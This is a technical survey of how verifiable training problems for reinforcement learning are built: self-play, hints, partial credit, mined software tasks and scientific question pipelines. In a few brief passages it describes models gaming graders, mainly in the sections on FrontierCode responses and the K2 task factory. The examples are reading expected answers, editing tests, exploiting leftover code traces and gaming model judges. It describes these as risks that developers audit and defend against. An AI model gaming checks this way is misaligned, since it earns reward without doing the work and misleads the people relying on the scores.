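In self-play, a model writes problems for itself or for a copy of itself, so the problems can become harder as it improves. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares several of these systems, starting with Absolute Zero and R-Zero from 2025. R-Zero trains two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes mathematics questions and earns more reward when the solver's repeated answers to the same question disagree, while a penalty discourages it from repeating itself. Agent0 adds tools to this loop, and SPICE draws its questions from documents.

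Some methods create software training problems by inserting bugs into working code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), agents create and repair bugs in real codebases without human-written issue descriptions or tests. In *SWE-growth* (2026), an injector model adds bugs, a student model tries to repair them, and a frozen teacher model attempts the same repairs with a similar budget. After each round, the system builds new bugs from the tasks the student failed.

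The systems differ most in how they check the answers.

| System | Tasks | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs | Runs the code |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | Agreement among the solver's own answers |
| Agent0 | Problems that need tools | Majority vote over answers |
| SPICE | Questions about documents | Reference answer from the document |
| *SWE-growth* | Bugs in repositories | Runs checks on the modified code |

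Running code gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. When the task is to fix a bug inserted into working code, the original code is a known solution, so the task is solvable as long as the tests are sound. Agreement among the solver's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct, because a majority can share the same mistake. The answers can also disagree because a question is ambiguous or has no answer, so rewarding disagreement could favour bad questions as well as hard ones. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds, though it is unclear whether faulty questions were the reason.

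Two later systems use the model's past difficulties to guide the problem-setter, instead of relying only on how often the model's answers disagree. *SPADE* stores earlier executable environments, labels them by skill, and uses this record to decide what to generate next. DiagEvo, the method in *Learning What to Practice*, records the causes of recurring errors and writes questions aimed at them.

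### More attempts at problems the model never solves

GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task, so a task provides no training signal when every attempt fails. Some tasks stay that way for much of a run. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked this during training on 64,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each. Many hard prompts went a long time without a correct attempt, especially with a weaker model. Some of the tasks with no correct attempts are broken, which a later section covers. For the rest, the simplest remedy is to sample more attempts.

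Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row. When they tested the untrained model on these problems again, it solved them 0.57% of the time on average, so at least some were within its ability. A problem with that pass rate needs about 520 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a problem with a 0.1% pass rate needs about 3,000.

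One success can be enough for a model to start learning from a hard problem. When Qu and colleagues trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until the model solved it by chance, and then rose quickly. Training on the full set of 256 hard problems, with only eight attempts per problem at each step, raised the average pass rate from 0.57% to 13.6%. A developer can therefore keep some zero-pass problems in a long run without using very large groups, although many early rollouts will provide no learning signal.

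### Hints and partial solutions

A hint can make the first success much more likely. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that adding a full solution to the prompt raised a model's average reward on hard competition problems from 0.091 to 0.790. But a model that only finishes someone else's solution may not learn to solve the problem alone.

Qu and colleagues give the model only the beginning of a human-written solution as a hint. They test several lengths and use the shortest that leads to at least one success. The model then trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems. It trains only on the reasoning it generates, not on reproducing the hint.

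The table shows results without hints. The hard problems were in the training set, while HMMT, a mathematics competition, tests whether the skill carries over to new problems.

| Training | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, any of 16 | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
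| Hard and easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard and easy problems, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

On the hard set, hints added 6.1 points with one attempt when the training mix included easy problems, and 1.9 points when it had only hard ones. But on HMMT, hints added less than a point when the mix included easy problems, and 6.8 points when it had only hard ones. Training the model to imitate the human solutions lowered its HMMT score, perhaps because their style differs from the model's own reasoning.

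Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with hints carries over to problems without them because the model often revisits the earlier steps of a solution while continuing it, and so practises reasoning it could also reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model not to restate or revisit anything in the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

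Models can also become dependent on hints. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that gradually withdrawing hints gave an average of 62.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.8% when the hints stayed. Longer hints weren't better in their tests. Showing the first half of each solution gave 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for the first quarter. They had excluded problems the model never solved, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence about zero-pass tasks.

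*AutoScaffold* (2026) uses an AI teacher to adjust how much help the model gets during training. The model still failed every attempt at about 22% of problems. When the teacher roughly doubled the help on these problems, the model solved 55–60% of them at least once the next time they came up. The teacher also tracks the model's performance on 200 separate problems without hints to detect growing dependence on help. All these methods need a solution to draw on, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that solutions and expert annotations are expensive to collect at scale.

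### Intermediate problems

A model can also work up to a hard problem through easier ones. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) asks a model to write three such "stepping stones" for a problem it is stuck on. Each must be strictly easier than the original and have a single answer. For example, a stepping stone might use small numbers, drop a condition or isolate a key step.

*Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined which kinds of stepping stone helped most on 100 hard competition problems. Most of the best ones kept the problem's structure but used smaller numbers or simpler constraints. Very few applied the same mathematical technique in a different setting. The experiment measured how much stepping stones helped in solving a particular problem, not lasting gains from training. But the result is consistent with the multiplication experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which a model learned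 long problems only when the training mixture contained enough lengths in between.

Easy problems with little connection to the hard ones can hinder learning on the hard ones. In the table above, adding easy problems cut the pass rate on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency for training to keep improving on problems that already yield rewards while progress on others stalls. In their test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one. The effect of a closely related easy problem is less clear, because the paper's text describes a slight speed-up and a figure caption describes a slowdown. Easy problems may still be worth including, since they raised the HMMT score from 31.0% to 37.2%.

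Similarity to the target is only a rough guide to whether an intermediate problem will help. A method called SOAR directly measures how much a solver improves after training on a problem-setter's problems, and rewards the problem-setter accordingly. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reimplementation that generates four groups of 64 problems, trains copies of the solver on each group, and tests them on problems that the original model failed in all 32 attempts. Each group goes through four training runs of ten steps, so scoring one round of proposals takes 160 training steps. Needing this much training may limit the method to small models or to problems that are especially valuable.

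### Partial credit

Partial credit can also get learning started on a zero-pass task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) scores software tasks by the share of requested checks that pass, so passing 3 of 12 earns 0.25. If the change breaks a test of existing behaviour, the score is zero, so the model can't gain by breaking old features to add new ones.

Partial credit can still lead a model to settle for incomplete solutions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen solutions before. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of them in 128 attempts.

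Ordinary pass/fail training made no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped at first, but improvement stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then switched a model that had started with this partial credit to pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its attempts passed every test. Its success rate then climbed abruptly and ended close to 100% on 100 test puzzles.

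Partial credit made complete solutions just common enough for pass/fail training to reinforce them. The puzzles all belonged to one family and a single strategy could solve them, so a varied set of software tasks may not produce such a sudden jump. The experiment also shows the risk of stopping early, because a developer who ended the run after 400 pass/fail steps would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

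### Does RLVR add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

If a trained model solves a problem that the original model almost always failed, it may have gained a new ability or become more reliable at something it could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a pass rate of p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers compare the trained model with the base model it started from, allowing each many attempts per problem (a large k). In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up or overtook them with many. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of the debate, Yue's group concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. The ProRL project reported the opposite result the same year, on letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly.

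The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross if training makes the model more reliable on some problems but stops it from solving others that it used to solve occasionally. Suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

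Several results from 2026 fit this pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because on a 30-problem test, the size of AIME, the fall in pass@64 would be one problem, from 20 to 19. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the distribution of models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the sceptical view for arithmetic but doesn't show what happens with more complex reasoning.

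Overall pass@k can also hide gains and losses that cancel out, so the total can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some on a benchmark outside the training data, while others became unsolvable.

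Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so no number of failures proves that the base model could never produce a solution. An ability can only be called new if the base model fails within a stated number of attempts. By that standard, the Manufactoria result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly every test puzzle. It may have done so by combining skills it already had, but the result is just as useful to a developer who needs the puzzles solved.

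GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but these results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI attributes the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require comparing the model before and after that stage, with the same number of attempts.

RLVR often mainly sharpens abilities that a model already has, but by late 2026 the evidence no longer supports the claim that it can do only that. The choice of problems appears to affect whether it does more. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate goals. In its experiments, its method's advantage came mostly from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base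 model could occasionally solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tested problem choice more directly, by restricting updates to problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the base model's.

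## Why train on problems a machine can check, and how does software supply them?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every rollout, and a large run produces too many for people to score. Grading the 100 million rollouts in the *Beam Model Technical Report* by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 8 million hours, or four weeks of full-time work for about 50,000 people.

Scores also have to be consistent, because GRPO trains the model on score differences between rollouts in the same group. If eight people each graded one of eight equally good answers, training would reinforce the answers that happened to get lenient graders. A program avoids this by applying the same test to all eight.

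Software provides many automatic checks, and customers will pay for the coding skill that models learn from it. Barber and Denain describe coding as a huge market in which training on tasks has already brought gains. Contracts for training environments of all kinds are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. AI developers also use coding models in their own research. Reflection had coding agents build many of Beam's software tasks, write the verifiers and search them for faults. A better coding model can therefore help prepare the training data for its successor.

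### The asymmetry of verification

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* sets out the general argument for training on checkable work. Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take a long time to fill in, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By his account, a task suits training when

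- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a reviewer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read a program line by line. The developer prepares the key or the tests once and can then score any number of rollouts.

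Wei also gives cases where the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years. Many scientific hypotheses also take much longer to test than to propose, which makes scientific work harder to turn into training problems.

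The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to verify, but he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Easy checking also isn't enough for learning, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem the model never solves. The law is more useful as a rule of thumb about where reinforcement learning is practical.

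Software has some but not all of the properties Wei describes. Many tests can run at once, but a single run may take minutes, and DeepSeek largely left software engineering out of R1's training because checking was slow. Tests are also less reliable than answer keys. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick the correct solution from several candidates, and the gains were larger in mathematics than in code. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the tests, because a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests and a correct one can fail over formatting.

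A program has to work for every input it might receive, and tests try only some of them. A layperson can see that the photos load on a website like Instagram, but can't tell whether the site leaks passwords or whether another engineer could maintain it. Yet Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works properly.

### From a past change to a training task

Public code repositories contain millions of past changes, many with tests. A programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. A merged change with tests can become a task with a known solution.

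One example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. In one of them, a user of the code-checking tool Pylint reports that its diagram generator ignores type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable should hold. To make a task out of a report like this, a developer would

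1. restore the repository to its state just before the fix, and delete the later history so that the model can't look up the answer;
2. install the other software that the project depends on, in the right versions, and save the result as a container, a package that runs the same way on any machine;
3. write the issue, which describes the problem without giving away the solution;
4. add the tests that came with the fix and run them on the old code, where at least one must fail;
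5. apply the known fix and run everything again. The failing tests must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

During training, the model gets the issue and the old code but not the hidden tests. Its own change replaces the known fix in step 5. The "fail-to-pass" tests check that the change solves the problem, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check that it doesn't break anything else.

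Few past changes pass all these steps. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reports how many pull requests remained after each stage of an automated pipeline.

| Requirement | Pull requests remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Installs, and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
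| Has a clear issue | 33,049 |
| Gives the same result in three runs | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Installing the projects was a major obstacle. An AI agent read each project's files, tried to install it, and revised its commands when it hit errors, but it succeeded only about 20% of the time with one attempt per repository. More attempts would help, since in a separate test on 103 tasks, the best version of the agent matched a correct manual setup 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten.

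The agent's model calls cost only about $1,900 in total. Computing was the larger burden. Building the containers took about 26,400 machine-hours, and storing them takes 26 terabytes. *SWE-Next* (2026) saves storage by reusing one environment for changes made around the same time. Its yield was similarly low, with 2,308 tasks from 102,582 candidate changes.

Requiring a linked issue removes about nine in ten of the pull requests that have tests. To use more of them, Badertdinov and colleagues also released over 120,000 tasks for which a language model wrote the issue from the pull request. Because the pull request contains the solution, the written issue may reveal it. A model judge checked 509 of these issues and found extra implementation details in 23% and an explicit solution in 2.4%, so some of the tasks are easier than they should be.

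Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, automate still more of the work. Their pipeline, Scale-SWE, uses one agent to build the environment, another to write tests, and a third to write the issue. The third agent sees the tests because the issue has to mention any functions they call that don't exist in the old code. Starting from 6 million pull requests, the pipeline produced 100,000 tasks. Four doctoral students checked a random sample of 100 and found 94 valid. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 6,000 faulty tasks.

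### Breaking code that already works

A developer can also create tasks by adding bugs to a working project. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) installs each project once and then creates hundreds of bugs in it. It uses a language model to add a mistake or to rewrite a function from its description, which often introduces mistakes by accident. It also undoes old pull requests, makes mechanical edits such as deleting a loop, and combines several bugs into one task. A bug becomes a task only if it makes at least one passing test fail.

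This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, or less than three cents each, though that paid for issue text for only 10,000 of them. Outside vendors charge $200 to $2,000 per task. The tasks take up only 295 gigabytes because those from the same project share an environment.

Some artificial bugs make better training material than others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate successful repairs of each kind of bug, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 9.2% of the problems after training on bugs made by undoing pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after mechanical edits. These results are effectively tied, since the margins of error are nearly two points. The model did worse, at 5.7%, after training on bugs that a language model had added on request, which typically changed only three lines.

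Zhao and colleagues argue that real changes are better training problems than artificial bugs. They trained the same model to imitate solutions from each of three collections, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 64.0% with Scale-SWE and 54.8% with SWE-Gym, an older set of real changes, compared with 54.6% with SWE-smith's artificial bugs. SWE-Gym matched SWE-smith with only 2,400 tasks, which suggests that a real change is worth more than an artificial bug. Scale-SWE's lead is harder to interpret because it also covers far more projects than the other two. The test problems were themselves real changes to Python projects, which favours training data of the same kind. The ranking might also differ under reinforcement learning, since the experiment used imitation.

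Most artificial bugs are small. For larger tasks, Reflection removed whole features from working projects and had the model rebuild them. An agent reads a project's documentation and code, picks a substantial feature, deletes it along with its tests, and describes the missing behaviour in a new issue. Hidden tests check how the feature behaves as part of the whole program, so the model can build it differently from the original. The project's other tests must still pass after the deletion. The feature's own tests must fail while it is missing and pass when the agent restores the original code.

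The main risk is that traces of the deleted code survive, for example in automatically generated files. Reflection rebuilt those files, scanned each container for leftover copies, and used other agents to find and exploit any traces it had missed. The finished tasks can span several files and subsystems, and they require the model to design a feature rather than find a fault.

The three main collections differ considerably in variety.

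| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 128 | Python | Bugs added to working code |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079, plus over 120,000 with model-written issues | 3,617 for the main set | 20 | Past changes |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | 5,200 | Python | Past changes, with model-written tests and issues |

Reflection drew on all three for Beam's initial pool, and balanced the programming languages when it cut the pool down.

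### What makes a software task hard

The size of the code change is the easiest thing to measure about a task, but it is an unreliable guide to difficulty. In both SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, the median task involves three files and a few dozen lines of code. The largest tenth of SWE-rebench V2's tasks involve changes to at least nine files or 181 lines. The benchmark in Lu, Pan and colleagues' *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) requires smaller changes than DeepSWE but is harder for models, because its requests leave more for the model to work out and its grading is stricter.

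Yang and colleagues note that an agent finds and fixes a bug much more easily if the issue compares the expected behaviour with the actual behaviour, or includes code that reproduces the fault. A developer can therefore make a task easier or harder by changing only the text of the issue.

Difficulty also varies by programming language. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested seven models on 300 of their tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of the Python tasks but only 15% of those in Go. Across all five languages, the models' average pass rates ranged from 9% to 25%. Those rates would suit reinforcement learning if they held for individual tasks, but an average can combine tasks a model always solves with tasks it never solves. Stronger models have also appeared since the test, so current pass rates may be higher.

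Some tasks are hard only because they are faulty. The tests may require a name that isn't in the issue, or the issue may depend on a web page that the model can't open. Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to flag tasks with such faults, then compared them with clean tasks of similar size and language. Gemini solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the flagged ones when given three attempts at each. A later section covers what happens when developers who select for low pass rates pick up faulty tasks.

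### Passing tests and good engineering

The main objection to training on software tests is that a code change can pass them without being good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better design trade-offs. Tests can also pass a change that doesn't work or fail one that does.

OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In the Pylint problem, for example, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem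 from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and its tests check all three even though the issue describes only one.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were hard for o3. The flawed ones number 82, or 16% of the full 500. That is still enough to explain why progress had slowed, because a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

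Some models passed the flawed tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the web framework Django had added the parameter the tests required. In a training pool, tests like these would penalise correct fixes and reward a model for remembering the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* listing "Flawed".

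Better tests would still miss much of what maintainers care about. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain. Each task uses several kinds of checks.

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Runs hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to names the agent chose |
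| Does the project still build and meet its style rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Would the agent's tests have caught the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the change leave unrelated code alone? | Limits which files, and how many lines, it can alter |
| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | Has a language model review it against written criteria |

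The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would reject a change that failed any one of them. Such a change scores zero. Any other change gets a score equal to the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

Lu and colleagues give an example in which the model had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so no ordinary test would catch the problem. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker, so the change scored zero.

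Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raises the standard further. Its reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and each task has 43% more blockers. It also emphasises thoroughness, so if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the model should fix both. The table shows some scores from the October launch.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
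|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Every failed attempt scores zero and a successful one scores at most 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts. By the benchmark's standard, maintainers would merge at least that share of its work. The tasks became larger as well as stricter, so the drop from version 1.1 doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from quality standards.

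Cognition has a stake in the results because it also trains SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company made the model by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning, and reports SWE-2's score on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on that version and by 6.2 on the new one. The gain from training therefore carried over to the harder benchmark, even though SWE-2's score fell by more than half. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but makes the grading hard for outsiders to assess. Epoch AI labels its listing *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

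OpenAI and Cognition seem to disagree about tests for unstated requirements, which OpenAI counts as a flaw and Cognition includes on purpose. Such a test is fair if a competent programmer could infer the requirement. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation` from the Pylint issue, but someone who reads the surrounding code can find the second copy of a bug. `LOG_WARNING` is harder to judge. The request said to use the function for all warnings, but many maintainers would ask for a small correction instead of rejecting the whole change.

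### How developers respond

One response is to make the issue and the tests agree. Badertdinov and colleagues list the functions and classes that the tests expect, and developers can add this list to the issue. Adding it makes the task fairer but less realistic, because people who report bugs rarely name the functions that will fix them. FrontierCode instead keeps its requests short and adapts the tests to the solution.

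Reflection used two agents to look for mismatches in Beam's tasks. The first tried to write a solution that fitted the issue but failed the tests, which would show that the tests were too narrow. In the Pylint problem, a fix that used a different function name would have exposed that flaw. The second agent listed the requirements before seeing the tests, checked whether the tests covered each one, and then tried to pass the tests with incomplete or incorrect code. Reflection discarded the tasks that failed these checks.

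Another response is to pay experts for better tasks. OpenAI favours problems that specialists write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. FrontierCode's developers each spent over 40 hours per task. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and reviews often found subtle cases that the merged change had missed. Automated collections usually treat the merged change as correct, so they may contain similar oversights.

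At 40 hours each, 100,000 tasks would take 4 million hours, about half as long as grading all of Beam's rollouts by hand. Training on quality at that scale would therefore rely largely on language models as judges, which FrontierCode already uses for readability and style. A model can learn to game such judges, and DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in R1's reasoning training because of this risk.

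Reflection limits this risk by using a model judge that can only reject changes. The judge reviews changes that have already passed the tests, and any change it identifies as a cheat gets no reward. Misleading the judge therefore can't earn a reward for a change that fails the tests. A developer could apply the same rule to design and readability, but a judge that is too strict about style would then deny reward to code that works.

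## How is scientific work turned into checkable problems?

Scientific questions rarely come with a program that can mark the answer, unlike software projects, which often come with tests. Developers therefore pick out the parts of scientific work that a computer can check quickly. The table lists their approaches, starting with the one furthest from a real experiment.

| Approach | What the score measures | What a check involves | What it leaves out |
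|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer questions | Agreement with a reference answer | A text comparison or a call to a judge model | Choosing questions and gathering evidence |
| Computational tasks | Whether the output passes hidden checks | Running a script | Problems with no known answer |
| Improving a method | Progress on a measured quantity | Minutes of computing | Large experiments and the choice of what to measure |
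| Simulated laboratories | A correct conclusion about a hidden system | A quick calculation | Anything the simulator's author didn't include |
| Physical experiments | A measured result | Hours to months, plus materials | Work that nobody can repeat many times |

The model does more of a scientist's job further down the table, but checking its work doesn't always take longer, because a simulated experiment can finish in an instant.

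### Questions with short answers

Forums such as the physics and chemistry sites on Stack Exchange contain plenty of expert questions, but Reflection found few that it could use directly as training tasks. Forum posts have no answer key, often ask for an explanation, and may depend on earlier messages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that rewrites them:

1. A model turns each post into one or more self-contained questions. A request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk, for example, becomes a question about its value for mass M and radius R.
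2. The model extracts a short reference answer from the replies.
3. It rewords the question until the reference is the only correct answer, for instance by specifying the units.
4. A model attempts the question several times, and the judge used in training marks the attempts.
5. A final review looks for wrong references, ambiguous wording and inconsistent marking. If several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong.

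Step 3 exists because science answers are harder to mark than they look. Algebra software can compare mathematical answers, but Reflection sends science answers to a judge model. When the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. Two correct attempts could also differ because one used 9.8 m/s² for gravitational acceleration and the other used 9.81 m/s².

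An inconsistent judge distorts GRPO's training signal, just as inconsistent human graders would. If all eight attempts at a question contain correct reasoning but the judge rejects two over rounding, each rejected attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each accepted one +0.58.

Rewriting also removes some of the science. The original disk question asked for a derivation, but a model can answer the rewritten one by remembering ½MR². Reflection's filters should catch this example, because they remove questions that a model can answer by reciting a formula. They also remove requests for a proof or a written explanation, which a short-answer checker can't mark. The final pool of mathematics and science questions was 65% mathematics, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and only 4% biology.

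Research papers are a larger source of biology questions. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) generated 345,000 questions from 77,700 papers. Most are multiple-choice, so a program can mark them by exact match. But answers are marked against the papers' claims, so if a claim is wrong, the reward will be wrong too.

Hsu and colleagues also wanted the questions to reflect what biologists now study. Botany featured in 16% of the biology questions in an existing textbook-based dataset, but only 0.6% of recent papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Computational biology featured in 0.6% of the questions but 45% of the papers. The researchers therefore removed questions on over-represented topics until the mix was closer to PubMed's.

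They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 150,000 of the questions.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| GPQA, biology questions | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Average | 33.7% | 42.8% |

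The average gain is substantial, but the largest part of it comes from GPQA's biology set, which has only 19 questions. On SeqQA, the starting score was below that expected from random guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from learning to commit to an answer. Most of the gain also doesn't seem to depend on research papers. Training on biology questions that Nvidia generated without them raised the average to 39.2%, compared with 40.4% for 50,000 of the questions from Hsu and colleagues.

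Multiple-choice questions also bring back the problem of guessing, which is why Reflection excludes them. With four options and groups of five rollouts, the size used here, a model that guesses at random gets a mixture of right and wrong answers 76% of the time. Lucky guesses should roughly cancel out over many questions, but they add noise to every update.

### Problems that need a computation

A task can instead require the model to work something out with code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a "task factory" for scientific problems of this kind. It consists of written instructions that a coding agent follows without supervision:

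1. Read a log of earlier attempts to find neglected subjects and recurring mistakes.
2. Search Stack Exchange or research papers for a problem with a finite, checkable answer. Reject proofs, opinions and questions that need an answer in prose.
3. Compute the answer with a script, write the task and its verifier, and run the reference solution. Abandon the task after three failures.
4. Have an open model attempt the task four times, and work out why each failed attempt went wrong.
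5. Repair an ambiguous instruction or a faulty verifier once, then test the task again. Keep tasks that are hard for legitimate reasons.
6. Label the difficulty from the pass rate and record the attempt in the log.

Every task must also pass three checks. First, the reference solution must succeed, while empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers must all score zero. Next, an audit looks for ways to get full marks without doing the work, such as reading the expected answer or editing the tests. Finally, a second model reviews the finished task without access to the first model's reasoning.

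The factory produced 9,220 tasks from 15 sources. Stack Exchange supplied 5,517 of them, including 1,678 in chemistry and 1,359 in biology. Papers supplied the other 3,703, and their largest subject was numerical analysis, with 1,566. Of all the tasks, 65% are labeled hard, 31% medium and 4% easy.

These labels are rough because each task was attempted only four times, and they apply only to the model that made the attempts. Some tasks with no successes may be broken (see the next section).

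The K2 team noticed that agents generally solved problems that had a closed-form answer or needed only one call to a software library. Agents struggled when a problem combined several concepts, when the obvious method failed on an unusual case, or when the answer was a large structured output instead of one number. The team preferred problems that were hard because of the science, not the programming. A specialist with a computer should be able to solve them in minutes, which excludes most open research questions.

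Automatic production also tended to narrow the subject matter, because several agents searching the same source settled on the same few problem types. In materials science, for example, most tasks ended up being about elastic tensors and Debye temperatures until the team gave each agent its own subfield.

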